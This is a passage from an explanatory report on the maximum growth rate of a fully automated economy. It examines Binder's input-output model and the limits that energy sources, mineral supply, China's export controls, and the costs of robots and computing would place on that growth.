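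The method's greatest weakness is that it uses dollar averages. Suppose advanced chips make up a tenth of a sector's sales and need $3 of equipment per dollar of yearly output, while the sector's other products need $0.50. The average is $0.75. If the growing economy needs only the advanced chips, the model understates the equipment required by a factor of four. A similar error could occur with real chips, because the model uses a single capital intensity for the whole computer and electronics industry, including chip plants. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concedes that he may have missed a chip bottleneck because it is "hidden within a larger sector".

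Averaging can also make the estimated growth rate too low. The OECD tables, which have only 45 sectors, give the US a rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the 398-sector tables. Binder attributes the difference to broad sectors that combine industries with high and low capital needs. Coarse data therefore seem to understate growth on the whole, but they could still overstate it if one essential product is much harder to make than others in its sector.

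Input-output tables have a good record on more modest projections. Binder mentions that in 1945 Leontief projected US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy of 1950 was still similar to the one in his tables. An economy with sixteen times today's share of machinery would be much further from the data, and it would include some products that the US hardly makes. The model allows no trade, so it assumes that imported equipment is made with the same inputs as the products of the closest US sector. For instance, the most advanced machines for printing chips come from the Netherlands, and US tables don't record the inputs needed to build them.

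Binder published the work as a series of online posts, without peer review. The appendices contain the data and most of the formulas. He wrote them with heavy help from Claude and calls them less polished than the main text. His May 2026 revisions to the robot and computing sectors lowered the growth rates moderately. A large mistake in the 2017 rates is unlikely, because the simple comparison of GDP with the capital stock gives nearly the same answer, but there is no such check for the rates of 1.69 to 1.84.

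Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the growth rates depend on full automation and on what owners do with their output, and industry data can't settle either.

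The assumption of constant returns to scale could be wrong in both directions, since larger production runs usually make goods cheaper while poorer deposits make mining more expensive. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in mining costs do little to slow growth. Oil and gas are the exception, and every rate given here for an automated economy, except those in the last three rows of the first table, depends on the economy being able to keep burning them at today's cost.

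## Energy

Energy comes closer than any other sector to setting the pace of an automated economy. Every industry uses it, and power stations require capital worth several times their annual sales. Expanding the supply also takes energy, because the steel, cement and silicon needed are made in very hot furnaces. How tightly energy limits growth depends mainly on its source. Binder calculates that an economy burning oil and gas at today's costs could grow more than twice as fast as one running on today's solar panels.

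Nothing can replace energy altogether. Extracting iron or aluminium from ore takes a minimum amount of energy set by chemistry, and the best plants already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. However, energy sources can replace one another, so a shortage of one fuel need not cause an overall energy shortage.

### Energy payback time

A power source's energy payback time is how long it has to run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Like any other payback time, it limits growth. If it is T years, the economy can grow at a rate of at most 1/T per year.

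The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives an energy payback time for solar power of about one year, depending on location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports the institute's earlier figures for a rooftop system with Chinese-made panels, which range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. With these payback times, the shortest possible doubling time would be about four months in India and a year in Canada. Solar panels needed about 2 grams of silicon per watt in 2024, down from 16 in 2004, according to Fraunhofer ISE.

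These figures are too favourable for an economy that runs on solar power alone. A rooftop system doesn't need long transmission lines, and it can rely on other power stations at night. Energy analysts also usually spread the energy used to build a panel factory over the factory's whole life, so it adds little to each panel's total. In a fast-growing economy, most factories would be new and would have made few panels so far.

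Payback time also depends on how energy is counted. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of primary energy, which counts electricity as the fuel that power stations would otherwise have burned to generate it. If power stations turn 40% of the energy in fuel into electricity, a panel repays one unit of fuel burned in a factory furnace with only 0.4 units of electricity. If the furnace ran on electricity and needed the same amount of energy, the panel would have to supply a full unit, and the payback time would be longer than the published one.

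The solar industry is already growing fairly fast by this standard. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, reports in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that the world had more than 2,260 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024 and had added 553–601 gigawatts that year. At that pace, capacity doubles in a little under two and a half years. If the energy payback time is one year, making the panels added in 2024 took about 30% as much energy as all existing panels produced that year. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (IEA PVPS, 2026) reports that the market continued to expand in 2025.

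### Running down oil and gas

Fossil fuels repay their capital much faster. In Binder's calculation from the 2017 data, the payback time is about six weeks for oil and gas extraction and a month for electric power. But the supply of oil is fixed. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly 500 billion barrels went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Making the economy four times as large would take another 1,500 billion, which is all the remaining recoverable oil, even if nobody used any for transport or heating. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in two years. After including those other uses, Binder concludes that oil could support little more than one doubling.

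Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of the recoverable supply. It could support an economy eight to ten times today's size. There is enough coal for any plausible economy, but burning it at that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. One reader of Binder's work pointed out that companies already make oil from gas and coal. Binder agrees that substitutes are plentiful and says his limit applies only to today's production methods.

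Fuels also become more expensive long before they run out. Oil from fields on land in the Middle East breaks even at about $27 a barrel, while Arctic oil needs about $90. To test the effect on growth, Binder raised the capital that oil and gas extraction needs per unit of output. If this requirement doubles, the economy's maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 per year to 0.73. At five times today's requirement, the rate is 0.58, which lengthens the economy's doubling time from ten and a half months to a little over fourteen. At twenty times, the rate is 0.23 and the economy takes three years to double.

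The economy would probably never reach the worst of these cases, because builders could switch to another energy source first. Binder's maximum growth rate with nuclear power is about 0.50. Judging from his figures, growth based on oil and gas would fall to that rate once extraction needed about seven times today's capital. Further depletion would then matter little, because the economy would grow faster on nuclear power.

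### Running everything on electricity

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models this switch with cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. It works out which goods go into each type of power plant and replaces all direct use of fossil fuels with electricity. The table shows the economy's maximum growth rate if one source supplied all the power. These figures assume the central cost for robots and chips, and plants running day and night.

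| Power source | Rate at 2023 costs (per year) | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 |

All of these rates are below the 0.79 that oil and gas allow at today's extraction costs. If solar panels, batteries and reactors cost what they do today, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than to one.

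Factories that run all night can't realistically rely on solar power without storage. A reader objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough either, and Binder agrees, adding that batteries can be expensive. In the 2030 column, the first four hours of storage add about nine months to 1/g, the time the economy needs to reproduce itself. If each further hour added as much, twelve hours of storage would reduce the growth rate to about 0.27, a doubling time of about two and a half years. This extrapolation is crude, and builders would have good reason to use some wind or nuclear power instead.

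The table leaves out construction time, which would matter most for nuclear power. Suppose the materials for a reactor are committed two years before it opens, on average. Invested elsewhere in an economy growing at 0.5 per year, they could have grown by a factor of e^(0.5 × 2) = 2.7 by the time the reactor opens, so the reactor in effect requires 2.7 times as much material. A solar farm built in a few months hardly has this problem.

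The model also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of energy from fuel. That ratio is reasonable for vehicles, because electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines. It is too high for many furnaces, which need heat whether it comes from electricity or fuel. Steel and cement would make up a large part of a fast-growing economy, so this assumption probably makes the rates in the table too high.

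Falling prices could make up for some of this. Fraunhofer ISE reports that the price of solar panels has dropped about 27% on average with every doubling of cumulative production. If that continued for five more doublings, panels would be almost 80% cheaper. But part of the past decline may have come from savings on labour, which would matter much less once robots did the work.

Binder later calculated payback times for an electrified economy powered by large solar farms. The payback time of electric power rises from 0.08 years to 1.57, while that of steel hardly changes. Power generation alone then limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48. Because this economy has no offices or other capital for human staff, it should grow faster than those in the table. But its rate is lower than the table's 0.61 for solar at 2023 costs, so the two calculations must estimate the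 cost of the power system differently.

Binder considers the solar payback time of 1.57 years broadly in line with published estimates of about a year. This figure covers the energy that goes into the solar farms, directly and through suppliers, but not the energy needed to build more panel factories. The fossil figures agree less well with other work. Binder describes published payback times as around one year for all present-day ways of producing energy, about ten times what he calculates for oil, gas and today's power stations. If the payback time for these sources were a year, they would limit growth to about 1 per year, below the 1.15 he finds for the whole fossil-fuelled economy.

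In Binder's test, making energy free raised the fossil-fuelled economy's growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5, which helps show how much the energy source matters. An electrified economy with free energy should also grow at about 1.5, since its power source would no longer make a difference. The table compares the three cases by the time the economy needs to reproduce itself.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Time to reproduce the economy (years) | Part due to energy |
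|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 1.5 | 0.67 | none |
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 1.15 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Large solar farms | 0.48 | 2.08 | 68% |

With fossil fuels, energy is one of many things that limit how fast an automated economy grows. With today's solar technology, energy accounts for two-thirds of the time the economy takes to grow, so it is roughly right that a single sector sets the pace.

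### Solar panels that last one year

The payback time of solar power is long partly because builders want panels to last. pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems* (2024) describes a typical European rooftop system whose panels last 30 years. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from panels that last this long. Binder therefore worked with Claude to design a solar power system in which every part lasts only a year and uses as little material as possible.

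The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, generate the power. Perovskites are a class of crystals that absorb light strongly. At a sunny site, the film would deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, which the film would generate in about 28 hours.

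The rest of the system takes several times as much energy to make. Converters raise the voltage, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust again. They return only about 55% of the energy, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, but their main ingredient costs very little. The whole system takes 0.90 megajoules to make for every watt it delivers, an energy payback time of 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into the lines and other electrical equipment. Leaving out the batteries would lengthen the payback time to 12.3 days, because the lines would have to be thick enough to carry the noon peak. If factories used the power where it was generated, the payback time with batteries would be only 4.3 days.

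These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. Binder adds it by finding out how long each factory must run before the energy it puts into its products equals the energy that went into building it. For an aluminium smelting cell this takes 16 days, since the cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies 62. Equipment in an economy growing at rate g has an average age of 1/g. A production step that adds t days to the payback time, in a factory that takes b days to break even, therefore adds t(1 + gb) days once the factory counts. The growth limit is the solution of

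g × (T₀ + gS) = 1,

where T₀ is the payback time without factories and S is the sum of t × b over all the steps. With T₀ = 10.4 days and S = 154 days², the limit is 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| Panels, lines and batteries | 7 |
| The same, plus light factories designed to last a year | 13 |
| The same, plus delays in processing materials and building factories | 16 |
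| Panels, lines and batteries, with factories as capital-intensive as today's and no delays | 32 |

The delays are short because robots do the work around the clock and each factory is next to the one it supplies. If every step also involved twelve days of transport and waiting, the shortest doubling time would still be about a month.

Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts are unproven. The design assumes perovskite cells with an efficiency of 25%. Cells of this type have reached 28% in the laboratory, but manufacturers don't yet make them on a large scale. The film would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin moisture barriers. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, whereas a year has 8,760. Binder also relied on Claude to estimate the weight of the factories and how long they would take to build.

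Even if the design's ten-day payback time is far too optimistic, energy could still stop being the main limit on growth. With a payback time of 100 days, energy would limit growth to about 3.7 per year before counting the factories, well above the 1.5 that the rest of the economy allows with 2017 methods. If the delay due to energy shrinks in proportion to the payback time of solar power, cutting that time from nineteen months to two would raise the economy's growth rate from 0.48 to about 1.2 per year. Cutting it further to ten days would add much less.

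Better smelting could shorten the payback time further, but only to about three days, because the chemical minimum for making the materials wouldn't change. Land also limits growth. Covering all the world's land with this film would yield about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the world's present energy use. Reaching that level would take a little more than eight doublings. An economy that doubled every year would need over eight years, but a power system that doubled every 16 days would run out of land in less than five months.

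### Queues, permits and physical delays

Anyone who wants to build a power station in 2026 faces delays that these growth rates mostly leave out. Turbine and transformer makers have order backlogs of several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* ignores these backlogs because they reflect the length of the queue, not the time needed to build the equipment. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make.

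Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has a backlog of 300 orders. A new customer waits three years, but if the factory doubles its capacity, the wait falls to a year and a half. Treating the wait as construction time would greatly underestimate the maximum growth rate. In the earlier example of a plant that produces enough in a year to build another like it, the growth rate is about 0.82 per year with a three-month delay and 0.35 with a three-year delay.

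Binder is right to leave queues out of a maximum growth rate, because an economy with the right mix of industries would have enough transformer factories. But today's economy doesn't have that mix. Manufacturers would first have to build the missing factories, and they may hesitate if they fear the boom will end. This is one reason to expect a slow start, and Binder himself thinks electricity output would take about four years to double from today's level.

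Permits and grid connections also cause delays that more robots would not shorten. New power lines need planning permission and often the consent of many landowners, and a finished power station may have to wait to be connected to the grid. Binder assumes no such delays, so his rates apply only where governments are willing to approve projects almost at once.

Some delays would remain even without queues and permits. Concrete needs time to harden. The linings of high-temperature furnaces crack unless they warm up slowly, which adds one to two weeks before a plant that uses them can start. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. These delays last at most a few weeks, so they matter for an economy that doubles every two weeks but hardly at all for one that doubles every year.

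Data centre developers now want power sooner than utilities can build new power stations and lines, so they face waits for grid connections and permits. They can avoid the wait for a connection by putting solar panels and batteries next to the data centre, but they still need land, equipment and local approval.

In a fully automated economy, the machines that replace workers would use little of the power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and replaces four people, while a server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130. Replacing one manual worker requires a share of both, which comes to about a third of a kilowatt. Present world energy use is more than 2 kilowatts per person. The estimate for computing is very uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If AI needed ten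 times as much computing as the paper assumes, replacing a manual worker would take about 1.2 kilowatts.

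## Minerals

Unlike oil, which is burned, most metal stays in the economy. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nearly all the copper people have ever mined is still in use, in buildings, cables and machines. To double its stock of equipment with today's designs, the world would have to mine about as much copper as it has in all of history.

Minerals can limit growth in two ways. Miners may have to turn to poorer ore, which takes more machinery and energy per tonne of metal. Or supply may not grow enough in the time available, however high the price, for instance because a metal is produced only as a by-product of another. Poorer ore would barely slow the first two or three doublings of an automated economy. Supply that doesn't respond to price is a more serious problem, but mainly for metals that industry uses in small amounts and can often replace.

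### Poorer ore

Copper ore is mostly worthless rock with a few grains of copper mineral in it. Miners dig it up, grind it and separate out the grains, which gives a concentrate of about 30% copper. A smelter then turns the concentrate into metal. If the grade of the ore (the share of it that is copper) falls by half, miners have to dig and grind twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Mining effort per tonne grows roughly as the inverse of the grade. Smelting takes no more effort, because the concentrate is the same. Based on the figures in *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979), mining and concentrating account for 62% of the energy used to produce copper from ore with 0.7% copper, so halving the grade would raise the total by 62%.

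Binder combines the inverse rule with estimates of how much copper lies in the ground at each grade. The average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and people have mined about 800 million tonnes. Doubling the world's capital stock would raise that total to 1,600 million tonnes and push miners to ore with about 0.37% copper. They would then need about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne (0.5/0.37). In an economy ten times the size of today's, the grade would be about 0.15%, and miners would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne as they do now.

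The table gives Binder's estimates of the mining capital needed per tonne of each metal, relative to today, if industry keeps using materials as it does now.

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
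| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron matters most, because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel. Even the poorest ore that miners use contains about half as much iron as the richest, so the cost of iron can't rise very far.

The tenfold figure for copper is doubtful, since it would require about 8,000 million tonnes in total. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports 1,500 million tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3,500 million in undiscovered ones. Together with past production, these deposits are enough for an economy about seven times today's size, or a little under three doublings.

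The USGS survey counts only deposits that present mining methods can reach. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) points out that for the most important type of deposit this means the top kilometre of the crust, so deeper mines would add to the total. But Skinner expected deposits to become rarer with depth, because most formed where hot water circulated in the top few kilometres.

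Reserves are much smaller, at 980 million tonnes. They include only the ore that companies have confirmed and can mine profitably at current prices, so they are a poor measure of how much is in the ground. Philibert and Arndt note that copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, even though miners extracted more every year.

### Why expensive copper hardly slows growth

Binder ran the same test on copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines as on oil and gas extraction. If the mines need ten times as much capital per tonne, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.788 to 0.770 per year, and the economy takes about a week longer to double. If they need twenty times as much, the rate falls to 0.751.

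The effect is small because these mines are a tiny part of what the economy has to build. At a growth rate of 0.788, the economy takes 1/0.788 = 1.27 years to reproduce itself. The tenfold increase adds nine times the original mining capital and lengthens this time by 0.03 years, so the original mines account for about 0.003 years, or just over a day out of fifteen months. If the owners could not build more mines, that small share would be a poor guide to mining's effect on growth, as the correction to Hulten's theorem shows.

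The test multiplies the mines' equipment and structures but leaves out their energy use, which also rises as ore gets poorer. For copper, this omission is minor. Philibert and Arndt report that producing a tonne took 69 gigajoules in 2010, and at that rate today's 23 million tonnes a year take only about 0.3% of the world's energy. The test also assumes that mining is already large enough. To double the capital stock in one year, miners would have to produce 35 times as much copper as they do now, and opening mines takes years. Finally, the test groups metals by value, so it would miss a shortage of a metal that sells for a few hundred million dollars a year.

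Other omissions make the test too pessimistic. Binder assumes that nobody finds a better way to mine, replaces copper with another metal or collects ore from the seabed.

### The mineralogical barrier

Skinner makes the strongest published case that metals will hold back growth, and it implies that the smooth rise in costs must end. In ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, which miners can separate from the rock, but in ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common minerals such as mica. To extract that copper, a refinery would have to break down the mica chemically. Most metals start to form their own minerals only where they make up about 0.1% of the rock. Copper ores run out at around that grade, and large bodies of ordinary rock contain less copper than that.

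Nobody produces copper from mica, so Skinner estimated the energy required from what it takes to extract aluminium from clay. At a grade of 0.1%, copper from mica would need about ten times as much energy as copper from ore. Ordinary rock also contains less copper, so going from ore with 0.7% copper to rock with 0.01% raises the energy per tonne of copper about 460-fold, to roughly 56,000 gigajoules. Producing today's 23 million tonnes a year that way would take more than twice the world's current total energy use.

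Skinner expected the same barrier for every metal that makes up less than 0.01% of the Earth's crust, including tin, lead, zinc and silver. He estimated that no more than a ten-thousandth of each such metal is in ore, and thought that people might eventually have to stop mining these metals. Past successes did not reassure him, because technology had never been tested by a real global shortage of any material. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium do not have this barrier because they form their own minerals in many common rocks.

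Philibert and Arndt are among the optimists, though they don't discuss the barrier by name. Producing a tonne of copper took about 70 gigajoules in 1930 and 69 in 2010, even though the ore grade fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. They expect technology to keep making up for poorer ore.

This record is less reassuring than it looks. The energy used per tonne fell to 53 gigajoules by 1970, largely because companies moved from underground mines to open pits, a change they can make only once. Between 1970 and 2010 it rose by 30%. Skinner's figures imply a 40% rise for the same fall in grade, so technology offset only a quarter of the expected increase. All of this ore was well above the barrier, so the record provides no evidence about the energy needed for ore below it.

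The disagreement is partly about timing. At today's rate of mining, the copper in the USGS estimate would last about two centuries. An economy that doubled every year and used copper as intensively as today's would exhaust it in about three years. Philibert and Arndt consider a doubling of yearly demand by 2050, and engineers had eighty years to adapt to the fall in ore grades they describe. Even with AI's help, three years is very little time to develop a new kind of mining.

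The seabed could supply some of the metal. Skinner himself pointed to the metal-rich lumps, called nodules, that lie on the deep ocean floor. Binder cites an estimate that the nodules in one part of the Pacific contain 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land, and 230 million tonnes of copper. That much copper is less than a third of what the first doubling would need. As of 2025 nobody was mining the nodules commercially, mainly because the international rules were unfinished.

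### By-products

Owners of copper mines that also yield cobalt decide how much to dig based mainly on the price of copper. Copper mines supply 78% of the world's cobalt and nickel mines 22%, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026). The only mine worked mainly for cobalt is in Morocco. Ore in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest cobalt producer, is unusually rich in cobalt, but the country's copper output in 2025 was still worth about four times its cobalt output at London prices. Doubling the price of cobalt would therefore encourage Congolese miners about as much as a 25% rise in the price of copper.

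They also have little reason to cut back when they can't sell the cobalt. *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026), another USGS summary, puts Congo's share of world cobalt mining at 73%. The government banned cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise prices, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas of up to 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of what the country mines. The Chinese company CMOC may export only 31,200 tonnes a year. According to Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause*, the company still plans to produce as much as 120,000 because the cobalt costs so little to extract. Other miners did respond, and Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that world mine output will drop from 267,000 tonnes in 2025 to 225,000 in 2026.

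The supply of a by-product still grows with the mining of its main metal, so it is not a fixed factor. If copper mining doubles along with the rest of the economy, the supply of cobalt roughly doubles too, so cobalt cannot slow an economy in which every sector grows at the same rate. It can only hold back products that need it in growing proportion to copper, as electric cars did when most of their batteries contained cobalt. However, replacing copper with aluminium would reduce the supply of copper's by-products, which Philibert and Arndt say include most of the world's selenium and tellurium.

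Dysprosium is a rare earth, one of a group of metals that occur together in ratios set by geology. The strongest permanent magnets need 2–4% dysprosium to keep working in hot motors. To obtain it, companies have to mine and process 50 to 100 times its mass in rare earths, and today's market could not absorb all the others if demand for magnets rose five- or tenfold. An automated economy could mine them anyway and throw away the surplus, which would make dysprosium expensive but would not limit its supply.

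### China's export controls

China refines most of the world's supply of several metals, even where many countries mine them. It mined 8% of the world's copper in 2025 but refined 48%, according to Flanagan. The International Energy Agency estimates that China has 91% of refining capacity for rare earths, as cited by S&P Global. Other countries could build refineries, but not in the few weeks' notice they would get of a sudden export control.

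In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for products made from them. According to Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and dysprosium oxide exports dropped to zero in May. Car makers and other manufacturers in the US, Europe and Asia ran short of magnets, and several stopped production lines for a time.

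Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, estimates that the US imported only 100 tonnes of dysprosium, terbium and similar metals and compounds in 2025, not counting what was inside finished goods such as magnets. Even at the price of terbium oxide, the most expensive of those listed, these imports would be worth about $100 million.

Magnet exports recovered once China issued licences, and by the end of 2025 they were higher than in 2024. Sanderson finds that magnet exports to the US were back at their 2024 average by July, but *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that US imports never returned to earlier levels and were 11% lower in November than a year before. Both may be right if the July recovery did not last. The drop in supply to the US is clearer for yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat. China sent the US 333 tonnes in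 the eight months before the controls but only 17 tonnes between April and December 2025, and aerospace firms began to ration it.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls that would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths. It suspended them in November after a summit with the US. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The April licensing rules were not part of the deal. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses, including rare earths, if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces.

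Gallium, which chipmakers use, followed a similar course. China supplied 99% of it in 2024, according to USGS figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.* China banned sales to the US that December and later suspended the ban. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the suspension ends on 27 January 2027 and exporters still need licences.

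China also depends on other countries. Much of the ore for its dysprosium and terbium comes from Myanmar, where a rebel army seized important mines in October 2024 and put a levy on exports. By March 2025, shipments to China were 89% lower than a year earlier.

New suppliers have been slow to appear. Japan put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas in 2011, after China had cut off supplies, but Lynas did not become the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide commercially until May 2025. Those fourteen years don't show how fast it could be done, because cheap Chinese supply left little reason to hurry. An automated world economy with open trade could use China's refineries, but a group of countries that wanted to grow without China would have to build its own first.

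### Substitutes and their penalties

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness and has a third of the density. To carry the same current as a copper cable, an aluminium one needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those wound with copper, which rules them out where space is tight. Aluminium ore is plentiful, so substitution limits the harm from a copper shortage.

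Replacing copper with aluminium in electrical equipment would not save much energy, however. Smelting the half tonne of aluminium needed to replace a tonne of copper takes about 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. If power stations turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, this requires 68 gigajoules of fuel, almost the same as producing the copper. Optical fibre can also replace copper in telephone networks, and plastic can replace it in water pipes.

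Batteries made with iron and phosphate contain no cobalt, and Ewing reports that they already have a significant share of the Chinese market. They store less energy per kilogram, which shortens a car's range but hardly matters for a battery at a solar farm. Cobalt is harder to replace in jet engines, which use it in alloys that withstand great heat. Nickel alloys or ceramics might replace these alloys, possibly with some loss of performance.

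Iridium is scarcer still, with world production of only seven or eight tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt of capacity, so the entire supply would be enough for less than 20 gigawatts a year. Another type, the alkaline electrolyser, doesn't use iridium.

Rare-earth magnets have the worst substitutes. Ferrite magnets, made mainly from iron oxide, can supply about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size as the best rare-earth magnets. Motors can also use electromagnets instead of permanent magnets, but this makes them heavier or less efficient. The extra weight matters little in a pump bolted to a factory floor, but a great deal in an aircraft or a robot's arm.

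In a growth calculation, such penalties raise the cost of equipment. If avoiding rare earths made every machine and vehicle 10% more expensive to build, the economy would take less than 10% longer to double, because buildings would cost no more than before. The factories that stopped in 2025 had no time to switch, because they ran out of magnets within weeks and redesigning a motor takes much longer.

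## Robots and chips

Robots and chips would replace workers in an automated economy, so their numbers would have to grow as fast as everything else. Both are inexpensive compared with the factories, buildings and power plants the economy also needs, and robot makers could probably expand fast enough. It is less clear whether chip makers could, because the most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company makes. How much this matters depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

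### What it costs to replace a worker

Binder's growth model treats robots and computing differently. Firms buy robots and keep them for years, as they do presses or lorries, so robots belong in the equipment matrix, B. Firms rent computing power from data centres, so computing belongs in matrix A, with the materials they use up. Every automated job needs computing, because the AI that controls a robot runs in a data centre. Manual jobs also need a share of a robot.

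*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Current prices are well above that, mostly because companies build humanoids in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. Their parts are much like a car's, and Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A robot that works around the clock at a job paying $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 robot earns back its price in about six weeks.

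The figure of 130 workers per server comes from a similar calculation. A server with eight AI chips can perform about 30 quadrillion calculations a second. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one quadrillion a second is probably enough to match a human brain. A person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes 0.23 quadrillion on average. The work of 130 people at $70,000 each is worth $9.1 million a year. A server that costs $425,000 with its share of the data centre would therefore pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. (*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at about a week, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

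These paybacks are calculated in money, at today's wages, so they show why investors would want robots and servers, but not how fast the economy could double. The price of work would fall as robots multiplied. Even if a robot earns its purchase price in six weeks, that money can't buy a second robot unless the factory, steel mill and power plant needed to make it already exist.

The growth model, which includes those other things, has a maximum growth rate of 0.79 per year at the central costs of robots and computing, with plants running day and night. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. That claim is too strong, because his own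 figure falls by about 40%, although an economy that doubles in a year and a half is still growing extremely fast.

### How much computing does a worker need?

Varying the computing requirement by a factor of ten understates the uncertainty. If Carlsmith's central estimate lies in the middle of his plausible range, replacing a worker could take a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, or a hundredth as much. The table applies Binder's server costs, including the $140,000 a year that a data centre earns from renting out one server, to both ends of the range.

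| Computing per worker, relative to the central estimate | Workers one server replaces | Data centre capital per worker | Rent per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 13,000 | $33 | $11 |
| Central estimate | 130 | $3,300 | $1,100 |
| Ten times | 13 | $33,000 | $11,000 |
| A hundred times | 1.3 | $330,000 | $110,000 |

Robots and data centres tie up roughly equal amounts of capital in the model, so each probably accounts for about half of the slowdown. On that assumption, needing ten times as much computing would by itself lower the growth rate to a little under 0.6. Needing a hundred times as much would lower it to about 0.16, a doubling time of more than four years. But in that case the rent would be higher than the wage of $70,000, so firms would keep people in most jobs and the economy would not be fully automated. Overestimating the computing needed hardly matters,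 because even if computing and robots were both free, the rate would rise only to 0.85.

The first AI systems able to do all human work could well need more computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate, because that estimate is of what should be enough in principle, and software rarely uses a chip's full speed. But a system built for one task may need far less computing power than a brain. Binder, who posts as djbinder, accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth substantially, but he doesn't expect such costs to last, because running an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Some of that saving comes from better chips, whose computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, according to Forethought. A shortage of the newest chips would therefore slow the fall in costs that Binder's argument relies on.

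### Could robots double in a year?

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought estimate how fast robots and their factories could multiply. They don't use input-output tables, and they assume today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to run it.

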